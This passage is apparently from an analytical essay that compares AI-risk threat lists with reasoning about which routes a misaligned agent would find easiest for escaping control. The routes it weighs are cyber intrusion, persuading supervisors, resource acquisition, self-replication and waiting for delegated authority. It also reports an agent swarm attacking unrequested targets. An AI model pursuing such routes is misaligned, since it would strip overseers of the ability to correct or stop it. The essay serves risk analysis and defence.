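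There was also an option for anything else. The second and third scenarios come from *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by Christiano.

The survey's respondents as a group spread their probabilities fairly evenly across the scenarios. An even average can hide strong opinions. If half of a group gave one scenario 90% and another 10%, and the other half did the reverse, each scenario would average 50%, although nobody thought the two equally likely. Individuals in this survey did disagree considerably, but most also had little confidence in their own estimates, so the survey offers little basis for a ranking.

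The question also differs from asking which route an efficient attacker would choose. A scenario might be the most likely cause of a catastrophe because people are careless, even if a misaligned agent would never choose it. The third scenario may not involve an attacker. All respondents answered before the release of ChatGPT, when AI agents could do very little.

No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have put the same question to a comparable group. The nearest large successor is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published by Katja Grace and colleagues in January 2024. They surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and part of the survey asked how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and manipulation of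 public opinion ranked second, with 79%. These results do rank the scenarios, but they mainly cover what people might do with AI, and the ratings combine how likely a scenario is with how bad it would be.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, which draws on a survey of experts, is more recent but much less specific. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that it ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th among the world's risks over the next two years and fifth over the next ten. That category covers everything from job losses to loss of control, so its ranking can't help anyone choose between defences.

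### Why some dangers come to mind first

Experts can list only the dangers they think of, and some are easier to think of than others. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used the term "availability" for people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This often works because common things are usually easier to remember, but it fails when something is memorable for another reason, such as appearing in the news or a film.

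*AI Doomsday Scenarios Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026), an Associated Press article in Claims Journal, describes some of what it calls the "more widely discussed" scenarios, including nuclear war, engineered diseases, runaway AI, and a takeover of the internet by a swarm of agents. This is a good way to choose subjects for a newspaper article, but a widely discussed scenario need not be an efficient choice for a misaligned agent. The article also mentions a report by RAND, a research organisation, which outlined an engineered-disease attack that humans still oversaw and carried out.

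People also underestimate whatever a list omits. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein demonstrated this in 1978 with a fault tree of reasons a car might fail to start. A fault tree is much like an attack tree, but it shows how something could break down. People who saw the full tree attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". The researchers then removed several main branches, which should have raised that share to about 47% because it now included the removed causes. People who saw the shortened tree gave it only 14%. Experienced mechanics also allowed too little for the missing causes.

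In the same study, a cause seemed more important when the researchers showed it as two branches instead of one. This suggests that the way an organisation divides a list can change readers' priorities even if the list isn't ranked. IST has separate entries for scheming, manipulation and deception but none for cyber intrusion, so readers could easily conclude that IST considers deceit much the greater danger. The mechanics in the study were experts on a machine whose faults had been known for decades, so AI experts may also overlook dangers missing from a list, though they are presumably better at noticing them than students are at noticing missing car parts.

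### The conjunction fallacy and movie-plot threats

Once a danger is on the list, people often explain it with a story. Details make a story easier to imagine, and this can make it seem more likely. In fact, each added detail is another thing that has to be true. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

The combination can never be more likely than one of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake of thinking otherwise the conjunction fallacy.

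In an experiment published in 1983, they questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations some time in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates, which a few large answers affect less than an ordinary average, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The professionals had judged the more detailed event over three times as likely, although it could not happen without the simpler one.

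No forecaster contradicted themselves, because each group saw only one version. The result shows that at least one average was wrong, but not which. Reading about an invasion may have made a suspension seem too likely. Or the first group may have put the chance of a suspension too low because they never thought of an invasion that could cause it, in which case the detailed story would have corrected an omission.

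Both effects matter for AI. Suppose a story about an AI takeover through cyber intrusion has five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones do. The whole story has only a 33% chance, although every step sounds likely. Cyber intrusion could still be a likely route, because there may be hundreds of other stories in which an agent uses it. Similarly, the vividness of Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example is not evidence that a takeover would happen that way.

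The wording of a question also affects how often people make the mistake. In another part of the study, Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks. About 65% of people gave the second group the higher percentage. When asked how many men out of 100 fell into each group, only about 25% did. Someone collecting expert opinions on AI could therefore ask in how many of 100 similar cases a plan would work, instead of asking for a single probability.

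Schneier complained of a related problem in counter-terrorism. His 2005 column *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots* argued that officials were defending against specific, cinematic attacks instead of terrorism in general. The following year he held a competition on his blog for the most unlikely but still plausible attack. He argued that defending against such a "movie-plot threat", even a plausible one, is worth the money only if terrorists choose that plot, and they can easily choose another. He preferred to spend money on intelligence, investigation and emergency services, because these help whatever the terrorists decide to do.

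This criticism applies much more to the newspaper article than to the official lists, since "cyber offence" and "unauthorised resource acquisition" are not plots. But there is pressure to turn them into plots. The Associated Press quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over safety, as saying it is very difficult to convey specific ways in which AI could end humanity. An audience unconvinced by a general warning will ask for particulars, and each one a writer adds makes the story more persuasive but less likely to come true.

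Sceptics can make the opposite mistake of taking a danger off the list because it resembles science fiction. In the same article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who advises OpenAI, dismissed arguments for the worst scenarios as "sci-fi". Some things that science fiction writers imagined later happened, and a scenario's resemblance to a film is almost no evidence about whether the method in it would work.

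### The case for lists

Despite these faults, lists have some advantages that a ranking based on an efficient attacker cannot easily match, mainly that they don't assume a rational attacker, or any attacker. An AI system might do great damage through a clumsy plan that an efficient agent would reject, because it learned the wrong goal in training, or because its behaviour changed gradually over months of use. IST includes goal misgeneralisation and drift for this reason. An analyst who considered only the most efficient routes to power would leave out both.

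Lists also depend less on any single assumption about the attacker. If an analyst wrongly assumes that an agent doesn't mind being caught, the whole ranking may be wrong. A committee whose members have different ideas about AI can agree that cyber offence and manipulation both deserve attention without agreeing on why. An unnecessary item wastes some effort, but leaving out the route that an agent actually takes could be disastrous, so it is sensible, up to a point, to include more dangers than any one theory of the attacker would predict.

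Another advantage is that many people know more than one. A specialist in computer security may think of attacks that an economist would miss, and the economist may notice that an agent could simply buy what it needed. Pooling also reduces random error in numerical estimates, provided that people don't all make the same mistake. If each of n experts makes errors with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ, the standard deviation of the error in their average is

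σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Suppose σ is 20 percentage points. The average of 100 independent experts would typically be wrong by about 2 points. If the correlation is 0.25, this rises to about 10 points, and consulting 1,000 experts instead of 100 would hardly reduce it. A list's makers would gain more by finding people who think differently than by inviting more of the same people. The shared membership of the European and international groups therefore matters, and it helps that the international group included some sceptics.

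Regulators also have practical reasons to like lists. An official can check whether a company has assessed all four risks in the European code, but it is much harder to check whether the company has correctly predicted what a misaligned agent would prefer. Without a fixed list, a company that didn't want to test for manipulation could argue that an efficient agent wouldn't use it, and there might be no way to prove the company wrong.

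A list is also more stable, which matters because companies need rules that last long enough to follow. An attacker's easiest route can change whenever a developer improves a defence. The chairs who drafted the *Safety & Security Chapter* recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, and emergency updates only in very rare cases. With AI advancing as fast as it did in 2026, two years is a long time to go without adding a new danger. But broad entries may still cover new methods, as "cyber offence" would cover a kind of attack that nobody had thought of in 2025.

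None of this helps a regulator decide what to do when there isn't enough money to study every item equally. The *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the depth of an assessment to be proportionate to the risk, so somebody still has to judge which risks are greater. If they don't model the attacker, they will probably rely on the same intuitions that produced the list.

Attacker-efficiency reasoning can correct some of these intuitions. An agent has no reason to prefer a dramatic plan, so an analyst can ask whether a simpler method would achieve the same thing as a movie plot. Writing out every step and multiplying the chances also makes it harder to commit the conjunction fallacy. But the analyst still has to start with routes that somebody has thought of, often taken from the lists the method is supposed to improve. Availability can affect the estimates too, because people who have read about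 many computer break-ins and few cases of AI persuasion may find it easier to imagine a break-in succeeding.

Schneier's suggestion of adding an "unknown attack" to each part of an attack tree is a sensible precaution, but somebody still has to estimate how cheap or likely that attack is. The people who looked at the incomplete car diagram were making much the same kind of estimate when they put the missing causes at 14% instead of 47%.

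## Cyber intrusion, persuasion and resource acquisition compared

Capability studies may replace some of this guesswork. A typical study gives an AI system a task and records how often it succeeds, and some also record the time and money spent. These results help an analyst estimate how much effort a route would take. They help less with estimating the risk of detection, since few tests include anyone trying to catch the AI. Success at an assigned task also doesn't show that a misaligned agent would choose the same method for its own purposes.

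### Cyber intrusion

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests AI models on simulated computer networks called "cyber ranges". In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that AISI had modelled on a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement on attacks with many steps, at a time when models were already improving quickly. About eight months later, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covered a much harder range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, failed in every attempt.

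*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI gave the models only an objective. The models tested their own theories about the network and built or repaired the tools they needed, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

In the work-averse model, attackers ignore most vulnerabilities because developing a new attack takes a lot of scarce skill. A price of $168 weakens that explanation considerably, at least for an attacker with access to such an AI model. That price is also trivial compared with what an agent might gain by escaping its developer's control.

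The test is much less informative about the risk to the attacker. Zero Energy had automated protection, but no human or AI was watching the network and responding to attacks. An agent with strong failure aversion would care a great deal about being noticed, so a perfect record on an unwatched network doesn't show that intrusion is a reliable route. The network was also small, with no real users and no cloud identity services, which most organisations rely on. Some of the usual Windows protections were off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI thinks bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. A misaligned agent inside a company might also start with access that these models lacked.

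AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit a model's help with hacking. One of these is the model's refusal of forbidden requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals help protect against human criminals, but a misaligned agent could attack on its own initiative, without any request to refuse. Monitoring for signs of an attack, whoever started it, would be more relevant to that risk.

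Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, has more mixed results. One of its test suites uses real software and hardware, with challenges in four tiers:

| Tier | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The improvement is large, but neither model solved any challenge in the top tier. Oddly, both did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. This may be chance, or the tiers may not match what is difficult for an AI model. If they don't, human judgments of an attack's difficulty would be a poor guide to the effort an AI agent would need, and arguments about what an efficient attacker would choose often rely on those judgments.

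Part of the effort of a cyberattack goes into finding a vulnerability, and part into developing an exploit for it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looks at the two skills separately. Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks, which mostly measure exploit development, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months).

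The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is less clear. In May 2026, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of credits to organisations that were using Mythos Preview to look for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, tried the model, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was very good at finding vulnerabilities, but that earlier models were too.

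An attack needs both a vulnerability and an exploit, so they belong under an "and" node in an attack tree. If vulnerabilities were already cheap to find, cheaper exploits would remove much of the remaining cost. But Epoch could not establish how much a model can find on a fixed budget, which is what an analyst most needs to know to estimate the cost of finding vulnerabilities.

So far, attackers don't seem to have made full use of these abilities. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing security updates at record rates for months, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. This may be partly because many possible attacks don't pay, as Florêncio and Herley point out, or criminals may need more time. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI-enabled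 attacks to grow because attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. In December, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

### Amodei's warning about the internet

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, starts from the OpenAI agents that broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. He describes a swarm that attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack, with agents sacrificing themselves for the group. The damage was minimal, but he argues that a more capable swarm with the same degree of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. Because AI is improving so fast, he worries that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers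 controlled remotely) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei wrote this in September 2026, so he means roughly March to September 2027. He offers the scenario as a reason to slow improvements in AI models until safety work can catch up. In the passage containing the warning, he doesn't explain how a takeover would happen.

*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) collected responses from security specialists. Numa Dhamani of iVerify called taking over the entire internet nearly impossible and very expensive because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. She thought it more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel found the idea "far-fetched" and complained that anyone can invent science-fiction plots without showing how one step leads to the next. Others were closer to Amodei's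 view. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel thought persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, because they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers.

Dhamani doubts that a swarm could control everything, and Madduluri thinks it could do enormous damage without that much control. Both could be right, and the possibility of such damage is bad enough to justify much of Amodei's concern.

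Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, raised an objection about cost similar to attacker-efficiency reasoning. An ordinary botnet costs its owner little to run, but a swarm of AI agents needs models and computing power, which Lee called "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". If the agents use a commercial model, the company that runs it can watch them and cut them off, while with an open model somebody has to pay for the computing.

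AISI's results allow a rough cost estimate. GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $11 an hour to run, so one copy running continuously for a year would cost about $96,000, and 10,000 copies would cost nearly $1 billion. Prices will probably fall, and agents might steal computing power instead of paying for it. But most devices in ordinary botnets, such as home routers and cameras, are much too weak to run an advanced model.

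An agent trying to escape its developer's control has no obvious use for the entire internet. Taking it over would require far more effort than hiding in a small part of it, and people everywhere would notice, so an efficient agent would probably do something quieter. But Amodei's worry doesn't depend on the agent being efficient, since a clumsy plan could still do enormous damage.

The threat lists are less specific than Amodei, and those that include cyberattacks mainly cover attacks by people using AI. AISI's results are also relevant to loss of control, because a model that can break into a well-defended network for a criminal could also do so for itself.

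### Changing people's opinions

In 2022, Christiano very tentatively guessed that AI would have more of an advantage in research than in manipulation. We now have much better evidence about persuasion. Three of the largest studies tested people in the UK and come from an overlapping group of researchers at AISI, the University of Oxford and other institutions. Their results support each other, but the studies aren't independent.

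In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models, each instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Their agreement rose by an average of 9.4 percentage points compared with a control group. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained.

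The experiments also compared several possible ways to make a model more persuasive. Some involve post-training, which is further training after a model has learned from a huge collection of text.

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different post-training | 3.5 |
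| Picking the replies that another model predicts will persuade best | 2.3 for open models, 0.6 for commercial ones |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Adapting the arguments to the individual | 0.4 |

Personal tailoring hardly made the models more persuasive, though many people had expected it to make AI dangerously so. The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims, and each additional claim went with a further shift in opinion of about 0.3 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model with the best combination of these features would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start.

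The more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. However, telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a side effect of making so many claims. In Carlsmith's terms, an inhibition against lying might therefore do little to stop an agent from persuading people, because the agent could still give them many true but one-sided facts.

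By 2026, AI was more persuasive in text conversations than the most skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with people in 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000 on top of their pay. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

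The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters made more factual claims afterwards, but still lost by 4.1 points. The AI's replies had averaged 294 words and begun almost instantly, while the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to similar limits on length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

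A company whose staff have to judge an AI agent's explanations might improve oversight by limiting how much the agent writes and how fast. The agent would still argue as well as some of the best debaters in the world, so the limits would reduce the risk that it misleads staff but not eliminate it.

### From opinions to actions

A misaligned agent using persuasion would need to get somebody to act, such as by approving a request or ignoring a warning. Changing people's opinions may not make them act, so the agent would gain very little from shifting an employee's views on housing policy, for example.

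*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 14,779 people in total. After talking to an AI model or having a neutral conversation, participants could sign a real petition on a separate website with their name and email address. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. They had less effect on actions that required money or more effort. In the first study, people gave 8p more of a bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition and made about two more clicks in a tedious task of up to 100 clicks that raised money for it. Most of the small effect on clicks may have come from just one of the eight petitions.

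The AI models and instructions that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most petition signatures. Telling a model to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signatures, but with only 15 conditions to compare in one study and eight in the other, they could easily have missed a moderate one. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures increased mostly among people who already did.

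An agent looking for help might therefore do better to find somebody sympathetic than to convert an opponent. People who already believed AI systems deserve more freedom, for example, might need only encouragement. But signing a petition takes a minute or two and carries almost no risk, whereas an employee who helped an AI system get round its safeguards could lose their job. The researchers themselves call the actions they measured "relatively low-cost".

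In the June 2026 study, AI models were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a fundraising company at getting people to donate to Save the Children, so AI's advantage isn't confined to what people say on a survey. But most people approve of a well-known children's charity, and giving to it breaks no rules. None of these experiments involved asking anyone to do something clearly against their interests or duties, the kind of act that matters most for loss of control.

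Another limitation is that all three studies paid their participants. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) doubted that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political arguments with an AI outside a survey. This matters a great deal for a propaganda campaign but less for an agent inside a company, because the staff who supervise it already have to read what it writes.

### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

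OpenAI has its own threat list for catastrophic risks, the Preparedness Framework. In the first version, from December 2023, persuasion was one of four tracked categories, along with cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. When OpenAI assessed GPT-4o in 2024, persuasion was the only category it rated above "low" risk. The company dropped persuasion from the list in April 2025.

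The revised framework tracked a category only if the harm was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. A harm was severe if it was on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI planned to handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

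Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told *Fortune* that the change was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, objected that persuasion could be especially dangerous for children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states.

The experiments partly support OpenAI. A single conversation has a moderate effect on political opinions, and more than half of that effect disappears within a month. A propaganda campaign would have to reach huge numbers of people, and others would have time to notice and answer it. Such a campaign seems unlikely to cause sudden or irreversible harm on the scale the framework requires.

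The criteria fit loss of control much less well. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that misaligned AI systems could use persuasion to influence their auditors. An agent might need to convince only one person, once, and if that person gave it access or approved its release, the result could be sudden and hard to reverse. OpenAI's proposed remedies would not help much, because rules against political campaigning don't cover an agent that misleads its own developers. Etzioni was right to object, but the danger of an AI persuading its supervisors is a better reason than the one he gave.

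In the same revision, OpenAI kept cybersecurity as a tracked category but moved autonomous replication to a list of research categories, which it would study but not formally track. This in effect gave cyber intrusion priority over both persuasion and replication, but OpenAI based the decision on how severe and measurable the harm would be, not on which route a misaligned agent would find easiest.

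### Money, computing power and self-replication

IST puts every unauthorised way of obtaining outside resources under one indicator. But an agent would use money, computing power and extra copies of itself for different purposes, and it might be good at getting one but bad at getting another.

How much money an AI can get depends mostly on how it tries. In the petition experiment, the average gain in donations was 8p per person. At the other extreme, Anthropic's benchmark of 405 smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, reports results in simulated dollars stolen. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview exploited every vulnerability that Anthropic tested. Human attackers had already exploited all of these contracts between 2020 and 2025, so the result doesn't show how much an AI could take from contracts still in use. Money is the reward in both cases, but the benchmark measures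 cyber intrusion and the donations measured persuasion.

An escaped agent would need a continuous supply of computing power to keep running. At the price of GPT-6.2 Astra in AISI's test, it would need to earn about $11 for every hour it ran to cover its costs. Many skilled people earn far more than that, so an agent that could do their work and find someone to pay for it could probably support itself. An agent that had escaped with a copy of itself would pay for hardware instead of a commercial service, and that could cost more or less.

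The hard part of self-replication is finding somewhere to run. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that two openly available AI models had made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. But the models did this on a computer they were already using, so they didn't have to obtain another one, pay for it or keep anyone from switching it off.

AISI's RepliBench, published in April 2025, covers more of the process, with 20 families of tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), running the copy on new computers, and keeping it running. The best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, or in nine if only the hardest version of each task counted. The models could rent computing power but had trouble passing identity checks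 and setting up lasting copies. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving fast.

These success rates overstate how reliably a model succeeds on a single attempt, because a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which reaches 50% when p is only about 7%. Failed attempts may have almost no consequences for an agent in a test, but in the real world each one could alert somebody. An agent with strong failure aversion would therefore care much more about its 7% chance on each attempt than its 50% chance over ten.

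AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that two leading models had reached success rates above 60% on its self-replication tests, though AISI still thought they were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. An agent has to complete every stage, so with a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would succeed only about 13% of the time. Those models are now a year old, and the jump from failing Zero Energy to solving it every time suggests that newer ones would do much better on at least the technical stages, though better hacking wouldn't necessarily help them pass an identity check.

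METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, came closer to attacker-efficiency reasoning in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). It considered whether AI agents running outside anyone's control could earn money, buy computing power and multiply. METR found no decisive barrier to their doing this on a large scale once they were capable enough. Like the lower-bound argument, this shows that a method might work, but not that an agent would prefer it.

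### A route or an input to other routes

Money by itself doesn't free an agent from control. A developer can still switch off an agent that has a million dollars, unless the agent has spent it on something that prevents this, such as computers the developer can't reach or people willing to help. The same is largely true of computing power. If the agent is still running where its developer can stop it, more computing power may make it more capable but no harder to stop.

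An agent could gain resources such as computing power by stealing them through cyber intrusion or by persuading somebody to grant them. If an analyst ranked resource acquisition against those two routes, many plans would therefore appear under two headings. In an attack tree, acquiring resources would usually be a step that several branches share, so adding up the branches would count it more than once.

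Self-replication is the main exception. If an agent had copies running on computers that nobody could find, its developer could no longer reliably stop it, which is loss of control by definition. But the agent might need to break into computers to make those copies, so it makes little sense to rank replication above or below intrusion.

A defender could still have good reason to give resources a high priority. If several routes depend on a supply of computing power, cutting it off would make all of them harder. Lee's point about the leash therefore applies to much more than botnets, since an agent that persuades people or replicates itself also needs computing power. However, the agent's developer may already provide plenty, in which case the agent would not need to acquire any.

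### Where the two approaches agree and differ

Threat lists and attacker-efficiency arguments overlap most on cyber intrusion. The European code and OpenAI's framework both include it, and at $168 a network, anyone estimating an agent's costs would now have to take it seriously. They differ on why it matters. The lists mostly cover criminals and hostile governments, while attacker-efficiency reasoning also covers an AI agent that breaks in for its own purposes. This difference arises because the lists sort cyberattacks by who is responsible or what harm they cause. The gap existed before the new evidence made it more serious. The European experts finished their code in July 2025, when no model had completed even the easier of AISI's two ranges.

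The lists disagree about persuasion. The European code and IST's indicators both include manipulation, but OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Christiano's argument that AI will probably be better at research than manipulation is one of the few attacker-efficiency arguments for ranking persuasion lower. It is weaker now that AI models out-argue champion debaters, at least in writing. The models have also become much better at research, so he may still be right about their comparative advantage, but an agent that is brilliant at engineering and only ordinary at persuasion looks less likely. Both the lists and the attacker-efficiency arguments rely on guesses about whether an AI could talk its own supervisors into something harmful.

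The disagreement about resources is almost entirely about method. IST treats resource acquisition as a warning sign, whereas someone trying to predict what an agent would choose would ask what it needed the resources for, and might find that the agent already had them. No test result could settle which approach is right, because they answer different questions.

Amodei's warning falls between the two approaches. As in an attacker-efficiency argument, he starts with a misaligned agent and considers what it could do with more ability. But he chose the outcome because of the damage it would cause, as people do when they compile threat lists, and didn't consider whether it would be worth the agent's effort.

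The measurements don't yet support a ranking of the three routes because each study measured something different. AISI measured hours and dollars for each network, Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes in opinion and counted signatures, and RepliBench counted families of tasks. Nobody can convert a 4.6-point advantage over a champion debater into dollars, for example. To compare intrusion with persuasion directly, researchers would have to measure how often each one gets an agent the same thing from the same organisation while its staff try to stop the agent.

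## Routes that need no attack

A misaligned agent may not need to break into anything or talk anybody round if people are going to give it power anyway. Companies and governments hand work to AI systems because the systems are useful, and the work often comes with access to money, computers and decisions. This suggests that the cheapest way for an agent to gain power may be to receive it. The argument has roughly this form:

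1. Open conflict with people might fail, and failure could cost the agent everything.
2. People already delegate to useful systems, and will delegate more as the systems improve.
3. An agent that does its work well will therefore become more powerful without taking any risk.
4. The agent can wait, because it will still exist later and still have the same goals.
5. It therefore has little reason to attack now.

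The first premise matters most for an agent that is strongly averse to failure. The conclusion is only about timing. The agent might still attack later, when success is nearly certain, or find that it no longer needs to.

### Authority that people hand over

Christiano's talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023) describes what he considers the most likely path to an AI takeover. In this scenario, long before anything goes wrong, AI systems run factories, warehouses and data centres, write most computer code, make most financial trades and handle complicated lawsuits, and they would also fight any war. People in these fields rely on AI to explain what is happening and advise them. The systems work too fast and in too much detail for people to check, so other AI systems do most of the monitoring.

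Christiano doesn't think such a world is necessarily bad. Even in his optimistic futures, AI systems acting together eventually become able to overpower people, but only after people have good reason to believe that the systems would not try.

A single system that rebelled in this world would probably lose, because other systems would oppose it or alert people. So while takeover is impossible, every system has a reason to behave well, whatever its goals. Once the systems could succeed together, Christiano sees two equilibria, meaning situations in which no system gains by changing course alone. In the first, each system expects the others to side with people, so none rebels. In the second, each expects the others to rebel, so all do. He compares this to a human revolt or coup. A shock such as a war could tip the systems from the first equilibrium into the second, and the easier a takeover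 would be, the fewer rebels would be needed to start one.

The talk supports the claim that delegation makes an attack easier, but not that it makes one unnecessary, since Christiano's scenario still ends in a takeover. He calls his conclusions somewhat speculative and puts their likelihood in the tens of percent. If the problem is real, he expects experiments to show clear signs of it first.

The third premise is weaker than it looks, because people usually delegate authority for a purpose and can take it back. An agent that manages a company's warehouses can move the company's goods, but the company would soon remove it if it filled the warehouses with goods nobody had ordered. Delegation becomes loss of control only when people can no longer withdraw the authority, perhaps because nobody else knows how to do the work. To judge how attractive this route is, an analyst would have to estimate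 both how much authority people have handed over and how hard it would be to take back.

### Losing control with no attacker

People could also lose control in this way even if no AI system has that goal. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work.

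In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Businesses make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because businesses need their work. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, both links would weaken. States also depend on people, who pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which can give its citizens less attention. In culture, harmful ideas have tended to die out with the communities that adopted them, but AI systems could keep such ideas going without human followers.

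Each step could make sense to whoever takes it. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but have little influence over what happens. In the worse one, people can't afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people noticed this and used the government to stop it, they could just move the problem. If a state taxed AI companies and gave the money to people who had lost their jobs, those people would depend on a state that no longer depended on their taxes. They would be better off for a time but would have less power to object if the payments stopped.

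*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. This assumption matters a great deal because the process would take time and would hurt many people while they could still vote, strike and protest. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons why resistance might fail, but they can't show that it would. They acknowledge that nobody has ever seen a society that didn't rely on human work.

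Asking what an efficient attacker would choose cannot reveal this danger, because no agent is choosing a route. Even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, companies could still replace their workers and governments could still stop needing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues stress that the process needs no "deliberate scheme or power-grab by AI systems". Treating the whole economy as the attacker would not help, because an economy doesn't compare plans and choose the most efficient one. Economists can study the incentives of the companies and officials involved, but this would not show what a misaligned agent would do.

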